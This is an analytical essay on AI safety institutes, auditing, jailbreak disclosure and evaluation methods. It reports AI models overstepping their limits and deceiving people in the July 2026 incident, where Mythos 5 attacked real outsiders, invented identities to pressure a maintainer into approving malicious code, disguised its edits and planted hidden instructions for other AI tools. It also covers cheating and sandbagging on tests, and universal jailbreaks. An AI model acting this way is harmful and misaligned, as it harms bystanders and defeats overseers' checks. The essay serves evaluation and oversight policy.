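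China isn't a member of the network and is building its own forum. On 17 July President Xi Jinping promised countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia cooperation through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that observers see the organization as a rival to American-led efforts. Governments that have only translated and marked other people's tests might find such an offer attractive, particularly if it came with computing power.

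The network has survived a change of American president and a change of name. The US skipped an exercise but remained a member, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* published the agreed practices on an American government website. But the network has so far worked on public benchmarks and models that were already available. Sharing secret findings about an unreleased American model would be much harder, because one member, the EU AI Office, can fine the company that made it.

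### Private auditors under public oversight

Private auditors would avoid some of this diplomacy. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out a full version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private firms to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms, which would write detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. The firms would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any firm whose clients did not achieve the outcomes.

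Competition might not improve the testing, because a developer may prefer the least demanding auditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent that by checking outcomes. This could work for self-driving cars, where officials can count crashes, but it works badly for the worst risks from frontier models, because a careless auditor's clients could go years without a disaster. Officials would have to judge the quality of the testing, which would require people who can test models.

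Today's arrangements are looser. The evaluator METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. It has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It plans to review the July 2026 incident in which models under test acted against real targets. But it depends on developers for access. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

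Illinois has gone further than other states. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers will then no longer be able to refuse auditors altogether, although a developer unhappy with one auditor may still be able to look for another.

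In the White House Accord of September 2026, developers voluntarily promised outside assessments. The leaders of Google, Meta and Anthropic signed it, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The signatories described the commitment as "morally binding". Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* reports that companies are to monitor their models during training and use, hire independent assessors, and set up committees of their own boards to receive the audit reports and make sure managers fix the faults.

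The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, similarly sees outside testers as a complement to internal safety work, and says the right mix depends partly on how much expertise a company already has. This role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. It is also unclear what an auditor could certify. The AI Security Institute thinks the science is too new for outside evaluations to give confidence that a system is safe, though they can encourage developers to try harder. For now, auditors can more reliably confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

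### What made peer review work in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry has policed itself through peer review for more than four decades. Joseph Rees told the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Nearly the same fault had occurred at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. The operators there recovered in time, but nobody made sure other plants learned from it.

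Within the year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of mishaps, works out which ones could happen elsewhere and tells every plant what to change. It also sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but at a private annual meeting INPO's president would tell the chief executives how their plants compared, and few of them wanted to rank last.

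Rees's title gives one reason they cared. After Three Mile Island, every utility knew that an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a stake in the others' safety. The utilities also mostly served separate regions, so they could share operating secrets without losing customers.

The other reason was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a letter condemning the company's leadership, and its top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom only after the regulator had acted. Plants did become more reliable during the 1980s, but the Commission was tightening its own rules over the same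 period, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

AI developers share some of this exposure, but unlike the utilities, they compete for the same customers, so a modest scandal at one company benefits its rivals. No American regulator can routinely order a frontier model off the market, and the export controls of June 2026 were improvised. The Accord's board committees resemble INPO's effort to get bad news to the top of a company, but they lack a meeting where rivals hear the grades and a regulator who can act if the board does nothing.

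### Payment, secrecy and the work left for an institute

There is good evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported more honestly after the change, and the factories then polluted less.

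Legislators could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a levy and letting a public body assign the auditors. With so few firms able to test frontier models, random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, and rechecking would matter more. Evaluators can also face pressure over access as well as money. Adan and colleagues stress that evaluators who rely on a provider for access may hold back findings that could lead the provider to withdraw it. A legal right of access would help private auditors as much as it would help an institute.

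Secrecy is harder to resolve. INPO's reports were candid partly because the public couldn't read them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep the reports INPO had volunteered confidential. The public then had to trust both INPO and the commission. In AI, some findings would help attackers, others are trade secrets, and the most sensitive tests are classified. Auditors who can't publish their findings can at least report them to someone other than the client.

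An institute is the obvious recipient, and under shared testing it still has work that neither auditors nor foreign partners can easily do. It can keep the classified tests, repeat a sample of private audits, and warn every developer about a weakness found at one of them, as INPO does with mishaps. Three government teams disagreed by more than six points on school maths, and private auditors will disagree too, so an institute could also give every auditor the same model with known weaknesses and see who finds them.

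In the US, such comparisons could be run by the NIST AI Consortium, which began in 2024 alongside the US institute to gather advice from companies and universities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium had grown to about 280 members by the time NIST renamed it in 2026, and that its six new task groups include one on testing and evaluation. NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements. If the consortium compared auditors without publishing the results, developers might learn which auditors to trust, but the public would not.

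## Do developers act on what institutes find?

Developers have fixed some of the faults that institutes reported to them. But almost every documented case relies on the company's own account, and outsiders can rarely check whether a fix worked.

### The first joint tests and the first reported repairs

When the US institute signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, NIST said it planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK institute. The UK's AI Security Institute published the joint results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the testers found several ways past Sonnet's safeguards, while o1 performed about as well overall as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Raconteur doesn't mention either company fixing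 anything in response. The tests showed for the first time that two governments could examine an unreleased model together, but they provide little evidence of how developers respond.

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of repairs in posts about their work with the US and UK governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) includes the only repair with a precise time. In July 2025, specialists from the US centre attacked ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for its user, and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

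At first the specialists thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. They kept looking and found a way to combine the flaws with a weakness in the AI itself, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. If the team had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported two apparently harmless bugs, and OpenAI might have acted more slowly.

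From May 2025 until after GPT-5 came out in August, the UK institute worked with OpenAI to test the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI let the testers switch off individual protections and read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, so they could see which part had failed.

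The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings that had let harmful material through unchecked, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, which separate dangerous text from harmless text. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

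This is the fullest public example of the experimentalist cycle in AI, because the institute found the faults and also tested the repairs. But OpenAI says only that "some" reports led to each kind of repair, and doesn't say how many reports it left unresolved.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. US and UK government testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic patched or improved its defences against them. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks rather than block only that one. This is better evidence of learning than a patch, because the company changed its understanding of the problem. However, Anthropic gives no severity ratings or repair times, and for one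 recent jailbreak it says only that it is using the finding to improve its safeguards.

The governments added almost nothing to these accounts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts, as NIST did when it credited the US centre's work with concrete security improvements. The institutes' endorsement makes it unlikely that the companies invented the repairs, but it doesn't supply the missing details.

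### Government testing in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports that, before the release, the UK institute's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against hacking. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

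OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI also had evidence from external red-teamers who attacked the safeguards, and the launch version blocked every severe hacking jailbreak verified in those campaigns. But those results came from OpenAI too, and the system card's account of the UK test doesn't explain why the company didn't supply a corrected version and wait for the result.

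Institutes also report how capable a model is, but the effect of those reports is harder to trace. GPT-5.5 completed one of the UK institute's simulated attacks on a company network in one of ten attempts. The US centre's experts saw a marginal improvement over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reserved some of the most advanced hacking help for vetted users, which would be a sensible response to both findings. But its own tests had produced similar findings, and it relied heavily on one of them in deciding that the model fell below the company's highest risk level. OpenAI might have made the same choices without either government's tests.

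A capability finding can also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. A developer that based its safeguards on the first result would have underestimated the newer version.

The latest case began when Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations during UK tests. After the institute disclosed the incident in August 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the institute to gather details for its own investigation, according to Business Standard's *AI goes rogue*. The institute then built a test based on recent cases of this kind and ran it on OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results.

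The test simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500. Users can therefore greatly reduce the risk by writing clearer instructions, but OpenAI doesn't describe any fix of its own alongside the results.

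OpenAI had already trained Astra to stay within its limits, and OpenAI's tests suggested that the training had worked. In a simulation based on the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Yet on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests used different situations, so both results may be right. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute was still studying whether that affected the model's behaviour.

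OpenAI released Astra with a monitor that can pause an agent when it seems to be exceeding its instructions. The monitor might catch the behaviour the institute saw, but OpenAI says it developed the monitor from its experience of using Astra internally.

The developers are the source for every case in this table.

| Model and date | What the institute found | Developer's response | Time to repair | Institute's retest |
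|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Two security flaws that could give an attacker control | Fixed both | One business day | None reported |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | More than a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards | Changed settings, enforcement and classifiers | Not given for each finding | Yes, in repeated rounds |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Several ways past the classifiers | Patches and one redesign | Not given | Testing continued, but no result for each repair |
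| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A universal jailbreak for hacking requests | Several updates | Not given | Failed because of a configuration problem |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Attacks outside the limits of a simulated exercise | None stated with the finding | Not applicable | None reported |

### How much harder safeguards are to defeat

The UK institute can measure progress without relying on a developer's account by timing how long its own experts take to get past a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts got past the first model's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort, and required a new universal jailbreak.

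The figure is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement the institute caused. The two models are anonymous, and if they come from different companies, some of the gap could be because one company was more careful than the other. The comparison also covers only biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. The institute usually found it much easier to get models to comply with other kinds of harmful request, and some models answered certain requests without any jailbreak.

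AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, including new training methods, real-time monitors and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. The institute contributed to the jailbreak work, and its reports helped Anthropic and OpenAI improve their monitors, but the companies designed and paid for all of these protections.

In the same report, the institute compared how capable models were with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so safeguards apparently don't improve just because models do. The institute thinks some models are better protected than others mostly because more effort went into their safeguards.

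Comparing a company's safeguards before and after it received a set of findings would be fairer than comparing developers that work closely with the institute with those that don't. If the close collaborators' models held out longer, that might be because companies that already care about safeguards are more willing to invite testers in. The institute doesn't publish its results in a form that allows the before-and-after comparison.

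Hours of expert effort may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool might need less time even if the safeguards had improved. This makes the six hours for GPT-5.5 hard to interpret. The figure is close to the seven hours from 2025, but it concerns hacking rather than biology, and the experts may have used different tools.

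### Borrowing from software security

Software companies have long experience of acting on outsiders' findings. Under the usual practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days. The researcher then publishes a description, usually with a standard reference number and a severity score, so that customers know what to update and how urgently. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, because the flaw will become public even if the company does nothing.

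In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published work on how far this approach can be adapted to AI safeguards. Much of the procedure carries over easily, because institutes already report weaknesses to developers in private. Some AI companies also run bounty programmes that pay members of the public for finding ways past their safeguards, as software companies do for bugs.

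A programmer can often fix a software bug by replacing the faulty lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits patterns the model learned in training, and a variation may still work after the developer has blocked the original. Anthropic's redesign was an attempt to deal with this. Developers can also keep a collection of old attacks and try them on every new model. OpenAI tested Astra this way and found no significant loss of protection against the jailbreaks it tried.

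Companies also need an agreed way to rate severity, so that a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon gets more attention than one that makes a model say something rude. When OpenAI tested Astra, it measured how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked, then checked whether the model became less capable while under attack, since an attacker gains little from a model that can no longer do the work. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met these criteria. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company was working with others in the industry on a common rating system. Until they have one, a developer can partly decide for itself which findings count as serious.

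AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they can't patch copies they no longer host, and users can easily remove the model's trained refusals. A finding made after release can therefore help only with the next model.

Of the practices used in software disclosure, a publication deadline would put the most pressure on developers, but it is difficult to apply here. An institute that published a working jailbreak because a company was slow to fix it would help attackers and might lose access to the company's next model. It would be safer to publish the date and severity of an overdue finding but not the method. Customers and ministers would then know that a serious weakness remained unfixed, which would give the company some reason to fix it.

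### Delayed releases

A delayed release would be better evidence than a patched classifier that findings matter to the people who run the company, because a developer can patch a classifier without losing sales. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it doesn't give an example of one.

In the clearest delay of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. It also postponed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI attributes these decisions to the attack and to its own assessment that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and cites no institute's finding.

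Other releases changed that summer because officials intervened. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and Anthropic switched off two models after the Commerce Department restricted them. Neither company was responding voluntarily to an institute's test.

The launch of GPT-5.5 is the closest an institute has come to changing a release. OpenAI updated the model's safeguards before launch because of the UK institute's finding, but it didn't hold the model back until the institute could check them. In all the documented responses to institutes' findings, developers have put engineers to work on the problem, but they haven't yet shown publicly that they will keep a model off the market for long because of a finding.

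### What developers would have done alone

Developers might have made some of these repairs without any institute. They test their own models, hire private firms and pay members of the public for jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. For Astra, one part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on powerful AI chips. The company's searches found new jailbreaks that helped with hacking, and it took measures against them.

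Government testers seem most likely to add something when they have skills that a company's own team lacks or approach a product differently. Exploiting the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for example, required expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI. OpenAI says outside experts help it notice problems it might otherwise miss. But the UK testers found some failures only because OpenAI had given them information and access that an attacker wouldn't have. Fixing those failures was still worthwhile, though it may have prevented less harm than one might expect from the number of reports.

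The published cases are also a biased sample. Companies have more reason to announce that they fixed a flaw in a day than that they ignored one. Institutes that want access to the next model have a reason to be tactful, and administration officials stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026. When institutes publish figures, they often don't name the models. Raconteur reports that tests of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Outsiders cannot match any of those behaviours to a company or a fix.

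Suppose an institute reports 20 serious weaknesses in a year and the developer repairs 12. If the developer describes six of those repairs and nobody mentions the other 14 weaknesses, the public sees six findings and six repairs. It can't tell from this whether the developer repaired 12 weaknesses or all 20.

### A dated log of findings

A shared log would replace these selected stories with a complete record. The institute would open an entry whenever it reported a weakness, and neither side could delete it later. Each entry would need:

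- the date of the report and the exact version of the model
- the type of harm and its severity, on a scale agreed before testing
- whether the developer already knew about the weakness
- the developer's response and its date, including any decision to do nothing and the reason
- the date and result of a retest on the version that customers use

After a year of entries, anyone with access to the log could calculate what share of serious findings developers fixed, how long the fixes took and how many passed a retest. They could also see whether a company had released a model before resolving a serious finding. The entry for GPT-5.5 would contain a report and a response, but the retest field would be blank, and OpenAI would have had to fill it in or explain why it hadn't.

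The third item would help show what developers would have done alone. A developer would hand over a sealed list of the weaknesses it knew about before seeing the institute's report, so that it couldn't later claim the institute's findings as its own. Suppose the developer's list has 40 weaknesses, the institute's has 15, and 10 appear on both. The institute has then found five that the developer didn't know about.

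The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The formula is

**estimated total = developer's findings × institute's findings ÷ findings on both lists.**

Here the formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 15 ÷ 10 = 60 weaknesses. The two teams have found 45 different ones between them, so about 15 remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, testers tend to find the same easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so more than 15 probably remain.

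Even the five new weaknesses might have turned up later without the institute. A small experiment could test this. The institute doesn't have the staff to examine everything before a release, so it could choose at random which parts of a model's safeguards to test first. If the developer repaired weaknesses no faster in those parts than in the others, early government testing would add little. The institute would report anything dangerous as soon as it found it, so the experiment wouldn't require anyone to withhold a known risk.

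Most of the log would have to stay confidential, at least until the developer had fixed the weaknesses. The institute could still publish totals for each company twice a year without describing any attacks. Companies would dislike the comparison, and under a voluntary agreement they could refuse to take part.

The log should also list each major model that the institute asked to test but didn't receive. In September 2026 ITPro reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK institute for the second time in a month. If the log left out such models, a company could improve its repair record by withholding its riskiest releases from the testers.

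## Do institutes correct their own methods?

Developers can fix only the faults that testers find, so an institute has to notice when its tests are misleading and change them. The UK institute has revised its methods several times since 2025 and has usually explained why. Its worst mistake came in July 2026, when models it was testing acted against real people. Outsiders can't judge the US centre this way because it has published almost no assessments since June.

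### Why a low score proves little

A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

A success can mislead too. An agent that finds the answer on a website, or benefits from a mistake in the set-up, scores better than it should. Tests of behaviour are harder still, because a model that recognises a test may not act as it would in ordinary use.

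### Computing budgets

An AI agent works through a long task by reading and writing text, which uses computing time. Testers count the text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and stop the agent when it reaches a limit. They then count the attempt as a failure, even if the agent was one step from success.

The UK institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimated their "time horizon" in hacking, meaning the length of task they could complete with 80% reliability. Task length was the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 staff estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 they had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The change raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview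 and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend as well, completing almost all the longest tasks within the token limit.

The institute needed harder tasks as well as larger budgets. If staff had only removed the limit, the models would have passed nearly everything, and a test that a model always passes can't show how far its ability extends.

Limits also distort the apparent pace of progress, as the AI Security Institute found when it raised them in mid-2026. If newer models make better use of long runs, a fixed limit holds them back the most. A government watching the trend may then think it has more time than it does.

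The institute has since released a free tool, optstop, which runs a test until the estimate of its result is steady. Testers can use the computing time this saves for longer runs.

The institute has also built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company. The designers didn't plant a way in. The institute announced on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the network in all 12 of its runs. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy is too different from the earlier tests for a close comparison, but their limit of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped the median run about 3% of the way through, and the institute might have concluded that the model couldn't take control of the network.

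### How much access testers need and get

Testers can also miss an ability because the developer shows them too little of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on their own material. With white-box access, they can read and alter all of the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access by combining these types with different amounts of information about the model.

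| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full reports of the developer's tests | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

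Testers who can read a model's probabilities can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers with black-box access who ask the question 100 times have a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), but an attacker who asks 10,000 times will almost certainly get it.

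Outside evaluators usually get black-box access for a few days. The UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they seldom have time to design new ones or find out why a test failed.

Developers often let the UK institute test models with the filters switched off, which gives it an advantage over most evaluators. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, however, testers who can only question a model still have black-box access, even if the model has no filters or trained refusals.

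Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. An outsider who can read a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries could reduce these risks. A company could give testers accounts that expire, record what they look at, and keep the model on its own servers. Giving testers more time also has a drawback, because developers keep changing a model before release, and the version that testers spent a month on may differ from the one customers get.

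### Models that cheat, hold back or recognise a test

The institute has more control over how it interprets results. On 21 July 2026, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which meant that scores might be too high. In a hidden-flag task, the software checks only whether the agent produced the flag, so an agent that took a shortcut gets the same score as one that broke in as the designers intended.

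Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the agent did, but a single run may now last longer than a working day, so the institute has published tools to help them read it. One of these, Transect, released in autumn 2026, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the record.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, has the opposite effect, because a model that does badly on purpose gets the same low score as one that lacks the ability. In December 2025, the institute published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It was based on an auditing game, in which one team prepares a set of models, some with a hidden flaw, and a second team tries to identify the flawed ones. The organisers can tell which methods work because they know which models are flawed. With a real model, they wouldn't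 know whether it was sandbagging, so they couldn't check the results.

Testers' defences against sandbagging depend partly on their access to the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, reading a model's reasoning can help distinguish apparent underperformance from a real limit on its abilities, and further training can draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. That training requires grey-box access, which evaluators often don't get.

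A model must be able to tell that it is in a test before it can adapt its behaviour to one. In April 2026 the institute ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed environment on its research platform to see what it could learn. Despite the staff's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and built a timeline of some of the institute's research. In May 2026 the institute published a report on how oversight of AI systems could weaken as they become more capable.

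### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. Staff ran seven models through the two networks 122 times, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data. They had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. They had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as evaluators commonly do to measure a model's full ability.

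According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment.

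On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. They declared a security incident, stopped the related evaluations and cut internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn the users the agents had contacted. The institute published an account on 4 August. It had found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

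The response on the day was fast, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The monitoring that detected them was meant to protect the institute's systems in general, and nobody had set up a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The institute made other mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. Those instructions don't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Staff also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they had previously seen no clear need to give that instruction to a model with safety training.

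The institute had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used tight network controls in all its other evaluations. On 21 July, it published its finding about cheating and OpenAI disclosed its own security incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. So the institute had both the warning signs and the means to act four days before the first agent went beyond the limits of its test, but apparently no routine for reconsidering old decisions.

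### What the counts can support

Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5, 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44 used five other models, which took no such actions. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs were all Mythos 5's. The rates were therefore 21% (9 of 43) for Mythos 5 and 3% (1 of 35) for Sol.

Rates from so few runs are very uncertain. A common way to express this is a 95% interval, calculated here by the Wilson method, which works better than the simplest formula when events are rare:

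**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

In this formula, p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The interval is about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time if the two models were equally likely to misbehave.

All of these figures assume that each run was independent, but the runs in July were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and material. Later agents found and used them. An agent that finds a fake account ready for use doesn't have to decide to create one, so one bad run could have made the next more likely.

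The 43 runs therefore contain less information than 43 separate trials. If they contained only as much information as ten trials, a result of two in ten would give an interval of 6% to 51%. The faulty instructions also complicate the comparison, because some agents faced a task that looked impossible and others didn't. The counts show that Mythos 5 misbehaved repeatedly and that Sol did so at least once, but they aren't a sound basis for estimating how often either model would do it again.

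### Changes to the test environment

AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

| Problem in July | Promised correction | Position by early December 2026 |
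|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Detailed network controls, and a reason for every decision to grant access | Controls in place by 1 October; Zero Energy ran with the internet off |
| No live monitoring of the evaluation | A monitor that can flag or block actions as they happen | In place by 1 October |
| Faulty instructions, and reliance on the model to respect its limits | A review of test design, with checks that each task is solvable as intended | Changes made by 1 October, but Zero Energy had a new set-up error |
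| Earlier misbehaviour that staff might have missed | An audit of past evaluations | A search covering close to four million messages |

Anthropic was making similar corrections after three incidents in which a configuration mistake had connected its models to the internet. It paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed them with a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Fewer people were looking for dangerous abilities in new models during these pauses.

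In October, the US centre and two other agencies recommended much the same precautions in a set of ten voluntary practices. They advised testers to let agents reach only approved network addresses and to place decoys that reveal when an agent has gone too far. Testing should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That last practice addresses the weakness the UK institute had admitted, because it makes a named group of people reconsider the risk each time.

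### Why Mythos 5 attacked

Better network controls would limit the damage from another such agent, but the institute also wanted to know why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. While working, the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had really misunderstood, clearer information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately,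 they asked it directly about its target.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the exercise. But while working on the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with 16 added statements. The number fell to three of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. Testers would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where the model might have given it more weight.

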